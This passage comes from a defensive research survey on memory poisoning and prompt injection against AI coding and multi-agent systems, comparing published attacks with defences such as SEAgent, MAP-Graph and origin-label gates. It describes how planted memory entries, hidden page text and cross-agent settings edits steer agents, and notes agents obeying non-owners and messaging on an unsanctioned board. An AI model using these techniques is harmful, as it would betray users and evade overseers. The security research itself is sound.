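Claude Code keeps notes on each project in memory files. Researchers at Cisco found a way to plant text in those files and named the attack MemoryTrap. The attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted code repository. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. Installing a package can run code that its publisher wrote. In Cisco's test, this code overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed settings that apply to all sessions, and it turned memory back on at each launch in case the user had disabled it.

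In the version Cisco tested, the program copied the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. Cisco planted a harmless rule about how to begin each reply, and the model followed it every time. When Cisco planted a more harmful text, the agent advised storing a secret access key directly in a project's source code, without warning about the risk. The planted text continued to affect the agent across projects, sessions and restarts.

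After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, that it deliberately lets scripts running as that user change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. The fix therefore reduces the authority of a planted entry but doesn't stop anyone from planting one. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the researchers behind MemoryTrap, calls this the right fix for the path the researchers found but asks how many other tools still implicitly trust their memory.

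Anthropic's position has some merit, because code that runs with the user's rights can already read the user's files and change projects directly, so poisoning the memory gives it no new permission. But poisoning does let the attack persist and makes it harder to recognize, since the bad advice comes from an agent the user trusts. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview with Idan Habler of Cisco, presents MemoryTrap as also showing spread between users and subagents. Cisco's own report demonstrates spread only across one user's sessions and projects, and mentions spread to team members as a risk.

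In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that spreads through files that one coding agent writes and another reads. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, developers often use two coding agents on the same code, for instance to have one review the other's work. Each agent keeps its settings and standing instructions in ordinary files. In the demonstration, injected text took over GitHub Copilot and led it to edit Claude Code's settings. When the developer next used Claude Code, it loaded the new settings and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings too.

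Rehberger reported this to Microsoft, whose security team did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might look into better mitigations. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, notes that well-designed agents could by then no longer change their own settings, but that running several agents in one environment reintroduces the vulnerability.

Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) described the same attack, found independently, in another pair of products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own settings but would rewrite the other's. Both tended to refuse when given the whole plan at once, so the protection depended on how much of the attack reached a single model. Codex ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that made Codex's settings read-only but left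 the project folder writable, and that folder held Claude Code's settings. Administrators can move sensitive settings outside the project so that project files cannot override them, but they must do this separately for each agent.

An attack through a settings file is more reliable than one through the shop's notes, because it does not depend on a search finding the entry or a model complying with it. However, it works by changing what the second agent is allowed to do, whereas the shop's payments agent misuses permissions its owner deliberately gave it. Locking the settings files would therefore stop Rehberger's attack but not the one on the shop.

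### Summaries and default permissions on Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes an attack on the memory feature of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building applications with language models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

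In the test, the victim gave the assistant a link to the attacker's page. Hidden text on the page targeted the summarising step, so the assistant's reply looked normal while the attacker's instructions went into the summary. When the victim came back a few days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and sent the booking details to the attacker's server.

This is a working example of the compaction route that Dash and colleagues measured, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. The researchers had left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter against prompt attacks, off. They had also given each user a separate memory, so a poisoned summary could affect only the user who had opened the link. Amazon responded that the problem is easy to mitigate by turning on Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 accepts that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack and says the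 platform itself has no vulnerability here. But it reports no test with the protections on, and the filters that Dash and colleagues tried on memory let many attacks through.

Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* examines AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, and a starter toolkit that Amazon supplied for setting them up. By default, the toolkit gave each agent a role with permissions across the customer's whole account. Any agent could therefore read or poison the memory of any other agent in the account if it knew that memory's identifier. Unit 42 found the identifier inside the other agent's software package, which the role also allowed any agent to download. An attacker who had compromised an agent with harmless tools could then plant entries in a privileged agent's memory.

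Unit 42 reported this to Amazon in November 2025. Amazon replied that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation, but the warning does not change the permissions of agents already running with the default role.

In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) repeated the attack in June with two agents in a test account. The attacking agent read the victim's conversation history and wrote a harmful record, which AgentCore turned into a lasting memory. Torkura says this record would make the victim leak data in every later reply. His evidence covers the write and the stored record, but he doesn't report how often the victim leaked data. His company sells the test as a service.

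The default role also let any agent call any other agent directly with a prompt, so an attacker would hardly have needed the memory. A narrower role prevents both kinds of access, and has little downside if the agents, unlike the shop's, have no reason to read each other's memories.

| Finding | What wrote the entry | What read it later | Could permissions differ? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
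| Cisco, Claude Code | Code in an installed package | Claude Code in any project | Not tested between agents | Anthropic removed memories from the system prompt |
| Rehberger, coding agents | One coding agent | A different coding agent | Yes | Microsoft saw no need for immediate servicing |
| Unit 42, Bedrock summaries | The agent's summarising step | The same agent | No | Amazon recommended Guardrails |
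| Unit 42, AgentCore | Any agent in the account | Any other agent in the account | Yes | Amazon warned against production use |

### MemClaw measured as a live service

Margalit and colleagues tested the access rules of MemClaw, the memory service with scopes, while it was in production. The results need some caution because three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind the service, and the group acknowledges that this is not an independent audit. The group has published its test program and run logs, so others could repeat most of the work.

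MemClaw's main scopes are nested: each agent belongs to a team, here called a fleet, and each fleet to a tenant. Margalit and colleagues state the rule for reading as a formal condition, which in slightly adapted notation is

$$w_i\in r_j \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{auth}(a_j,s_i,G).$$

Here $r_j$ is the set of entries that agent $a_j$ receives from a request. If $r_j$ includes the entry $w_i$, the governance rules $G$ must allow $a_j$ to view entries with that entry's scope, $s_i$.

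The test used four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for the fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, making 192 attempts. Of these, 28 were legitimate because 24 were by agents reading their own fleet's secret and four were by agents reading a secret they had written for themselves. The other 164 should have failed.

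An agent can read a MemClaw entry by searching or by requesting it by identifier. Requests by identifier returned the secret in all 164 cases, but they used a credential that covers the whole tenant by design, so this figure alone doesn't prove a fault. A smaller test with credentials for individual agents did prove one. MemClaw requires an agent to have trust level 2 to read another fleet's entries, but an agent at level 1 fetched one. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled the request checked only the tenant.

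The operator fixed this the next day. In a new test, all 36 requests by level-1 agents for other fleets' entries failed, and all 36 by level-2 agents succeeded. With 36 attempts per level, these results are still compatible with the fix failing up to about 10% of the time.

Through a separate flaw, search returned secrets in 72 of the 164 attempts that should have failed (44%), again with the tenant-wide credential. The repeat test covered only requests by identifier, so it did not retest search. In another experiment, 80 searches by agents outside the writer's fleet found nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the 44% rate.

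The formal condition restricts who may read an entry but not whose entries a privileged reader may act on, so delivering a false recall notice to a payments agent in the same fleet would satisfy it. In MemClaw, agents in the writer's fleet found a new entry in 117 of 120 attempts. MemClaw's trust levels also follow the pattern of the secrecy rules, since an agent at level 2 can read from more writers than one at level 1.

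MemClaw's handling of conflicting entries could also help an attacker. When it accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But an earlier check rejects entries that look too much like existing ones, and it rejected 206 of the 400 writes in this experiment. A correction often repeats most of the statement it corrects, so the service may reject a note that a kettle is *not* under recall when an existing entry says it is. A false entry, if accepted, could also displace a true one because it is newer. The experiment did not test whether a less trusted agent could displace a more trusted agent's entry this way.

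The clearest positive result was for provenance. Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries, each linked to the entry it came from. Starting from the last entry, their program reconstructed every chain in full and identified the right writer at each step, taking a little over a second per chain. The program had to stay below MemClaw's limit of ten writes per second, because earlier runs had lost chains when the service rejected an entry. The program also supplied the links between entries, and these were always correct, so the test shows that MemClaw preserves the origins that writers declare. A compromised research agent could leave out the web page behind its note, and the chain would still look complete.

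### Use by real attackers

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in actual use comes from marketing rather than crime. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends an AI assistant a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and the tools for making them were freely available.

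This shows that ordinary businesses will try to plant entries in an assistant's memory when doing so is easy and might bring in customers. The counts cover only attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant stored the text or changed its recommendations. Each attempt also targets the clicking user's own assistant, and no weaker agent passes anything to a stronger one. For the shop, the nearest equivalent would be a supplier whose website tries to get the research agent to record the supplier as reliable. The payments agent might then pay the supplier's invoices with less scrutiny, even if the supplier doesn't think of itself as an attacker.

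Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a test that came closer to everyday use than most, although all the attackers were researchers. In a live laboratory, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and the ability to run commands. Some researchers behaved normally and others tried to cause trouble. The failures they saw included agents obeying people who did not own them and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

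*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came from researchers. This is one practitioner's judgement, but he tracks attackers for a living, and his view is consistent with the disclosures. Some attacks may still have been missed, because, as Kasabji points out, memory poisoning leaves no malware or stolen credentials for an investigator to find, and its effects may appear weeks after the attacker has gone.

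The absence of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence that few have occurred if attacks are likely to be recognised and reported. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become known is then $0.95^{20}\approx36\%$ after 20 attacks and about 5% after 60. On that assumption, the lack of reports is decent evidence against a widespread campaign but weak evidence against a handful of careful attacks. If each attack had only a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of 60 had become known would be about 55%.

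### What disclosures and incident reports miss

Researchers can test Claude Code and Bedrock because both are publicly available, but they normally can't test a system that a company has built for its own use, like the shop's. They also tend to publish attacks that worked, often as a single demonstration. The disclosures therefore show what is possible in some popular products under particular settings, but not how often such attacks would work across deployed systems in general.

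How vendors define a vulnerability also affects which weaknesses are recorded. Anthropic treats scripts run by the user as trusted, Amazon considers the default roles unsuitable for production, and Microsoft did not treat Rehberger's demonstration as urgent. Each position is defensible for a single product. But when a weakness arises from how a customer combines agents, each vendor can reasonably consider it someone else's responsibility, so it may be missing from lists of product vulnerabilities.

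Incident databases also contain errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the number of companies as over 50. Microsoft reported 31 companies and over 50 prompts, so the summary probably gives the number of prompts as the number of companies.

A company may lack the evidence to recognise an attack. Torkura found that Amazon's audit log does not record writes to AgentCore memory unless the customer turns this on. Even then, the log hides the text of the entry, so it can prove that one agent wrote to another's memory, but a false recall notice looks the same in it as a true one. The memory store might still hold the entry, unless it has been merged into a later summary or replaced by a newer entry.

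Without the entry, an investigator would see a payments agent that made a bad refund with valid credentials, and could easily blame the model, which is the mistake behind Ahad and colleagues' Misattribution Gap. Delayed effects, like those in the simulations that Homeland Security Newswire describes, make the cause harder to find, because a reviewer who checks only the session with the bad refund may find nothing else wrong.

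An investigator also has to know which stores to examine, because shared state can arise without anyone designing it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

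## Tests of isolated memory, access rules and action gates

An owner may never find out why a refund went wrong, so it makes sense to stop a compromised agent's influence before it reaches the payments agent. The shop can give each agent its own memory, or restrict which agents can read and write each entry. It can also leave the shared memory open and check each refund just before it runs. Such a check is called an action gate when it is made outside the model. Most published defences combine several of these measures, so it takes some care to tell which one stopped an attack.

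### SEAgent: forbidden paths between labelled parts

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built on their formal model, combines separate memories with an action gate. Someone first has to label every part of the system. A tool gets five labels:

- what it acts on (local, external or physical)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- its sensitivity, meaning how much harm it could do (low, moderate or high)
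- whether its output is general or personal
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered

A database gets only the last two labels, and an agent gets only the last one. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks its graph of information flows against a list of policies, from most to least specific, and applies the first match. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

Each policy consists of a path, a condition on the labels along it, and a result, which is to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. This policy stops the smart-lock attack:

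$$\text{agent } A \to \cdots \to \text{tool } B:\quad \text{deny if } A \text{ is unfiltered and } B\text{'s sensitivity is not low.}$$

The third-party search agent is unfiltered, and the tool that unlocks the door has high sensitivity. If the lock agent tries to open the door after receiving a message from the search agent, the graph contains a path from the search agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call. Rewording the message would not help the attacker because the policy does not check its content. Similar policies cover unfiltered databases and unfiltered external tools, and another stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool.

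In SEAgent, a model chooses relevant items from the agent's separate record of past material at the start of each round. The model returns only index numbers, so it cannot reword the items. SEAgent then copies the items into the agent's context and restores their original sources in the graph, so a web result from last week is still treated as a web result.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central planner, the hub, assigns work to isolated tools. The attacks came from the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks, and the ordinary tasks came from the API-Bank benchmark. The last two rows give separate figures for tasks that need one tool, two tools, and three or more.

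| Test | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful tool results (InjecAgent) | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, harmful retrieved content (InjecAgent, extended) | 50–80% | 43–55% at the hub, 3–6% at an isolated tool | 0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| False positives | Not applicable | 5.3%, 18.3%, 5.9% | 0%, 0%, 5.1% |
| Correct tool calls | 70.3%, 79.3%, 63.4% | 54.0%, 37.3%, 37.3% | 74.7%, 71.3%, 67.9% |

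The 0% attack success rate depends on correct labels. With correct labels, the policies nearly guarantee it, because the attacks need a sensitive tool to run after the agent has read unfiltered text, and the policies forbid that. In most InjecAgent categories, the policies blocked calls about as often as the attack had succeeded against the unprotected agent. This suggests that the model still followed the injected instructions and the gate blocked the resulting calls.

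SEAgent produced only two false positives. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which had an unfiltered label, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such cases, but it would also let an attacker's edit through, since anyone can edit Wikipedia. The false positive rate is probably low partly because these tasks rarely act on outside text. A shop that pays invoices from suppliers' emails acts on outside text with every payment, and the policy would block each one.

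None of the tests used a store that several agents share. In the tests with retrieved content, a single agent read a database that the attacker had already poisoned. The only attack on a multi-agent system was in the smart-lock case study. A separate multi-agent benchmark had nine agents planning travel and five arranging mortgages, but it ran without labels or policies because a language model simulated the tools.

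SEAgent labels an agent by whether it comes from a verified source, regardless of what the agent reads, so the shop's research agent would probably count as trusted. The policy against unfiltered agents would then not stop a refund based on that agent's note. The graph leaves out writes to a store, so it would not show the web page the note was based on.

### MAP-Graph: trust from an entry's ancestors

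*MAP-Graph* keeps the shared store and controls both who may read an entry and which actions it may support. It records the sources and earlier entries behind each new one. A new entry's scope is the intersection of its sources' scopes, so an agent that may not read a source may not read a summary of it either. A permission filter removes every entry outside the reader's scope before ranking starts, and no degree of relevance can override it. The system then ranks the remaining entries by similarity multiplied by a trust value,

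$$\rho = S\cdot I\cdot F\cdot P\cdot V\cdot A,$$

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1.

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Lowest trust label among the sources | The label, or 0.80 if there is no recorded source |
| $I$ | Known problems among the ancestors | 1, multiplied by 0.25 for an untrusted or poisoned ancestor, 0.45 for a private one and 0.15 for a revoked one |
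| $F$ | Loss through rewriting | 1 minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each later step; never below 0.35 |
| $P$ | Permission to read | 1 or 0 |
| $V$ | Support from high-trust ancestors | 1 plus 0.05 for each, up to 1.20 |
| $A$ | Reliability of the agent that wrote it | 0.95 by default |

Suppose the shop's research agent saves a web page about a kettle recall and then summarises it in a second entry. The page has a trust label of 0.80 and no known problems, and there are no high-trust ancestors. The summary loses 0.10 for being a summary and 0.03 for being one step removed from the first entry, so $F=0.87$ and

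$$\rho = 0.80\times1\times0.87\times1\times1\times0.95\approx0.66.$$

When an agent proposes an action, the gate recalculates the trust of the entries behind it. The threshold is 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for other actions of low or medium risk, and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The support agent could therefore use the note to answer a customer, but the note alone could not justify a high-risk refund. Even if four high-trust ancestors raised $V$ to its maximum, $\rho$ would reach only about 0.79, still below the 0.85 threshold, because $S$ depends on the least trusted source.

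If someone had labelled the page as untrusted, $I$ would be 0.25 and $\rho$ about 0.17, too low even for an answer. Three other rules apply before the thresholds. The first blocks any high-risk action supported by an entry with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. The second sends a medium- or high-risk action back for checking, or to the user, if no usable entry supports it. The third covers problem ancestors in the remaining cases, and its response depends on the risk and the cause.

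The thresholds have a weakness because the gate compares them with the *highest* trust value among the supporting entries. Suppose the payments agent has also retrieved the customer's order from the shop's own records, with a trust label of 1. That entry scores at least 0.95, so the refund passes even though the only reason for it is a false recall notice. The gate would stop the refund only if someone had already labelled the notice's source as bad.

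### Results on 2,700 synthetic tasks

The benchmark has 2,700 generated tasks in office work, software engineering and research. In each task, four agents work in a fixed order, and the last proposes an action, which the test only simulates. The correct decision is to allow the action in 960 tasks, block it in 1,140, redact something in 390 and check again in 210. Each method ran once on the full set, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

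| Set-up | Task success | Exact decisions | Ordinary tasks allowed | Attack success | Unauthorised reads let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.52% | 40.37% | 84.33% | 33.56% | None attempted |
| One shared store | 67.30% | 40.93% | 88.78% | 30.89% | 100% |
| Separate store for each agent | 69.15% | 41.63% | 86.00% | 30.00% | None attempted |
| Private and shared tiers with access control | 69.07% | 41.85% | 88.67% | 33.11% | 43.08% |
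| Full system | 94.96% | 72.70% | 90.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Full system without permission filter | 96.00% | 78.63% | 89.44% | 0.22% | 100% |
| Full system without action gate | 69.44% | 42.63% | 90.00% | 34.89% | 0% |

Task success is much higher than exact accuracy because any intervention counts as a success when the correct decision is not to allow the action. The full system made 737 inexact decisions. In 601 it chose the wrong intervention, such as redacting when it should have blocked. In another 95 it interrupted permitted work, and in 41 it allowed actions that should not have gone ahead.

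A program that blocked everything would complete no ordinary tasks, yet it would score 64.4% for task success and 42.2% for exact decisions. The first four set-ups barely beat it on task success and do slightly worse on exact decisions, so the full system outperforms them partly because they are weak baselines.

In this benchmark, the attack also succeeds in a third of cases without any memory. Because it does not depend on the store, the benchmark is a poor test of isolation. Giving each agent a separate store reduced successful attacks from 139 to 135 out of 450, a difference too small to interpret from single runs. The access-controlled tiers adapt Collaborative Memory, so their figures may not reflect how the original would perform.

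The rate of unsafe actions varied widely by model. On a subset of 540 tasks, the plain shared store allowed unsafe actions in 29.07% of cases with Qwen, but in only 6.11% with Llama-3.1-8B and 3.52% with GLM-4-9B. *MAP-Graph* had the lowest rate with every model, from 0.19% to 2.04%, though there were fewer unsafe actions to prevent with Llama and GLM. The system clears its memory between tasks, so the benchmark does not cover notes that one agent leaves for another to read in a later task.

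### Whether read restrictions protect the reader

Like secrecy rules, permission filters do not protect the privileged reader, and the test without the permission filter supports this. Removing the filter let through every observed unauthorised read, but task success and exact accuracy rose, and unsafe actions fell from 41 to one. This is probably because the agents had more information to base decisions on, while the gate still stopped most improper uses of it. Measured leakage at the end of the tasks stayed at 0%, so a test that looked only at outcomes would have missed the unauthorised reads.

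The opposite test gave a similar result. With the permission filter but no action gate, attacks succeeded 34.89% of the time, about as often as with no memory.

*AIM* has the same limitation. It acknowledges that any user can add false information to the public memories that everyone reads, which is all an attacker needs to do. It also says users can alter existing public memories, which seems to contradict its rule that only a memory's creator may do so.

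Biba's read rule would protect the payments agent, but it would also keep out genuine recall notices. To let genuine notices through and stop harmful ones, something has to check each notice before it reaches the shared store.

### Checks on writing and sharing

The simplest such check is to stop untrustworthy agents from writing to memory. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a trust score, which falls if the agent's entries contradict others, attract flags or arrive in unusual bursts. An agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. In tests on simulated agents, honest agents ended with a score of 0.945 and a persistent attacker with 0.048.

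Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, also tested an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote harmful entries for another 100. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. This score is the share of evidence about the agent that is good, so if each harmful write counts equally, the score would have dropped below 0.3 only after about 77 of them. A research agent that plants a single plausible recall notice might not lose any trust.

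*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks the entries themselves when an agent writes or retrieves them, when they move from a private store to a shared one, and when another agent reuses them. The attacker in the paper controls one or a few agents in a system with both private and shared stores, which is quite close to the shop.

Xiong and colleagues compared the full set of checks with checks at retrieval alone, using the same risk scores. The test was based on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, but the agents only selected actions. The full set raised successful defences from 65.0% to 88.4% and cut attacks through retrieved memories from 21.6% to 0.1%. This is good evidence for checking entries before other agents see them, though the attacker did not know about the guard.

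The guard would also be harder to run in a shop than in a benchmark. After each task, it adjusts the trust assigned to the entries used, based on whether the result was correct. In the main tests, correctness was determined from the benchmark's reference answers, but the shop has no such answers for refunds.

The risk score is also weak against plain statements. It adds up eight weighted signals, most of them based on fixed phrases and metadata. Take a false recall notice that contains no instructions, with the maximum score for a doubtful source, one sign of having passed between agents and the default trust in its writer. It would score

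$$0.24\times1+0.20\times0.18+0.02\times0.5\approx0.29.$$

The cut-off for moving an entry to a shared store is 0.34. The score alone would not catch the notice, but the guard still might, because other conditions also apply.

### Gates that take their rules from the user's request

Another kind of action gate is based on the user's request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the request into a list of permitted tools and arguments, and the surrounding program blocks everything else. A memory entry naming an account that isn't on the list then has no effect, just as it would if the agent held a capability for only one supplier's account.

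The difficulty is keeping the policy up to date. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that an agent completed 12% of later tasks when the policy was fixed at the first request, and 68% when each request had a new policy.

But new policies can go wrong after compaction, when a summary replaces the earlier conversation. The gate looks for the request in the user's messages, and in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the program inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user.

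In one test, the user gave the landlord's account and then asked the agent to pay the rent. The attacker had supplied a notice that stated a different account as plain data. After a frontier model wrote a summary, the new policy permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another. Policies generated from the user's own words never permitted payment to that account.

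The proposed solution gives the agent and the gate different inputs. The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and keeps the message word for word. The agent still reads the summary, but the gate receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker action went through. If any tag or the sequence is wrong, the gate permits nothing, so an attacker who can tamper with the records can still stop the agent from working.

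This protects what the user has said, but the user often leaves something for a document to settle. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for these cases. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a gate accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. If the gate sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

$$p_L-p_A\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A).$$

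$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of the text the gate reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The proof is that the gate accepts any given text with some probability between 0 and 1, and the average of that probability cannot differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance.

If a false recall notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is 0 and the gate must accept both equally often, even with a better model or a stricter prompt. The shop could do better only by authenticating the notice's source, for example by accepting recalls only from the manufacturer's own feed.

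### What the defences cost

Isolating memory loses some of its benefit. On the 900 ordinary tasks in the *MAP-Graph* benchmark, the shared store allowed 40 more tasks than no memory did, while separate stores allowed only 15 more. Collaborative Memory's experiments suggest a larger drawback when agents need the same information, because they repeat look-ups. The underlying problem, described in *SMSR*, is that attackers use the same write path that makes memory useful.

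SEAgent's separate memories show mixed results. In the travel and mortgage benchmark, agents with separate memories used 32% fewer tokens in travel and 39% fewer in mortgages than agents that kept their full history. They also completed slightly more goals in travel and clearly more in mortgages. But that comparison did not include a shared store. On API-Bank, SEAgent with its memory switched on had 50% accuracy on two-tool tasks, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. Across all tasks, SEAgent averaged 68.29% and the unprotected agent 72.97%, a difference Ji and colleagues describe as modest.

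Gates also interrupt legitimate work. The full MAP-Graph system stopped 95 of the 960 permitted tasks, or about 10%. Most of these stops seem to come from the small model's caution rather than the gate, since removing the gate barely changed the share of ordinary tasks allowed, but the owner has to deal with them either way. At 200 refunds a day, 10% would mean 20 questions for the staff, who may start approving them without reading. In SEAgent, a user can answer such a question by permanently allowing the same pattern, so one careless click can reopen the attack path.

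All these systems depend on labels that must first be assigned. The benchmark for MAP-Graph supplied its trust and revocation labels ready-made. In *AIM*, a language model labels each memory private or public, and the index strictly enforces that label even when it is wrong. The five models tested chose the right label between 89.5% and 96.0% of the time.

For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators label 80 tools independently. Overall agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for sensitivity, at 0.77. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because of the risk of phishing. SEAgent's policies against unfiltered agents and databases don't apply to low-sensitivity tools, so they would not have covered this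 tool under the model's label.

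## Tests of labels that record an entry's origin

Every gate in the previous section works only if an entry has the right label when a privileged agent reads it. Origin labels are based on the principle that whether an entry can cause an action should depend on where its content came from, however sensible the text looks. For example, an agent should be allowed to take the account for a payment from the shop's supplier register but not from a stranger's web page.

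However, agents keep rewriting what they store. When the research agent reads a web page and saves two sentences about it in its own words, the new entry has a new author and new text. Unless the surrounding program copies the old label to the new entry, nothing in the store connects that entry to the page. Laundering is any transformation that hides an entry's untrusted source in this way.

### Three forms of laundering

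Yedidel Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes three forms. The most common is probably the agent's own summary of a harmful page, which reads like an ordinary memory and has no link to its source.

A trusted tool can also repeat untrusted text. Suppose the shop trusts its document converter, and the support agent uses it to convert an email from a fake supplier. The converter's output includes the attacker's account number, and a system that labels results by the tool that produced them marks the number as trusted.

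The attacker can also plant several entries that seem to agree. For example, if the attacker publishes the same false recall notice on three web pages and the research agent saves a note from each, a check that counts agreeing entries will count three.

### Malleable defences

Louck ranks labels from untrusted through agent to trusted. A defence $D$ gives every entry $x$ one of these labels. If $\mathcal{A}^*$ is the set of all sequences of laundering steps, the defence is malleable when

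$$\exists x,\ \exists \tau\in\mathcal{A}^*:\quad D(\tau(x))\sqsupset D(x),$$

meaning that some sequence of laundering steps raises an entry's label without consent from the user or a trusted source. A non-malleable defence never lets this happen.

The security condition, $\mathrm{Sec}$, allows an entry of untrusted origin to cause a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the action or the user has just authorised that exact action. Louck states three results about this condition. In the table, $s$ is a state that the system can reach, $C$ is the set of independent trusted sources that confirm the action, and "auth" is the user's authorisation.

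| Result | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a lineage link that laundering can edit, is unsafe | $D=f(\text{content},\text{link})\Rightarrow\exists s:\neg\mathrm{Sec}(s)$ |
| T2 | Without an origin label fixed at the time of writing, the system is unsafe | $\neg\text{fixed}\Rightarrow\exists s:\neg\mathrm{Sec}(s)$ |
| T3 | Fixed origin labels are enough if only two confirmations or an authorisation can override them | $\text{fixed}\wedge(\text{override only if }\lvert C\rvert\ge2\vee\text{auth})\Rightarrow\forall s:\mathrm{Sec}(s)$ |

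Louck checked these results with TLC, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. For T1, TLC found a three-step attack: store an untrusted entry, paraphrase it, and act on it. For T3, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

A real store has far more than three entries, so Louck also looked for a property that every step preserves. TLC started from all the states of the small model that have this property, including unreachable ones, and confirmed that no single step breaks it. Louck then argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, going through the possible steps one at a time and observing that the reasoning never uses the number of entries. Louck acknowledges that the general case still lacks a fully mechanical proof.

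T1 is false if read literally, because a gate that refuses every action is a function of content and never violates the condition. T1 also needs the assumption that the gate lets some harmless-looking entries cause actions, as any useful gate must. T2 shows only that this design fails without labels fixed when entries are written. It does not rule out another design that works without them.

T3 assumes that paraphrasing changes an entry's text and links but not its origin. This is the hardest part to achieve in a real system, where the agent writes a new entry and the program has to work out that it derives from a web page. Like *ClawMMU*, Louck's design gives a note the least trusted label among its sources. The program can't track what happens inside most tools, so a tool's result takes the least trusted label among the inputs to that call. This labeling depends on the program correctly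 identifying the channel through which each piece of text first arrived.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the store holds a note saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the research agent took this from a web page. The payments agent has an invoice to pay and proposes sending the money to the new account. Louck's algorithm then runs outside the model:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, $v$, from the tool call. Here $v$ is the account number.
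2. It collects $U$, the untrusted entries the agent retrieved that push towards $v$. If there are none, it allows the payment. Here $U$ contains the note.
3. It collects $C$, the independent trusted sources that confirm $v$. The shop might use its supplier register and a confirmation service run by the bank. With two or more, it allows the payment. Here the register still shows the old account, so at most one source can confirm the new one.
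4. It looks for a fresh authorisation from the user. This is a single-use token that names the tool, the account and the amount, so nobody can reuse it for another payment or swap the account after approval.
5. It finds no token and refuses.

An attacker gains nothing by adding "confirmed by the bank" to the web page, because the algorithm counts confirmations by the channel they arrived on, and this one arrived through the web page.

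A supplier that really has moved banks is treated the same way until someone updates the register. Its payment waits for a member of staff, which seems reasonable for a change of bank details. The same wait would be much more annoying for routine refunds based on outside information.

### The benchmark on eight models

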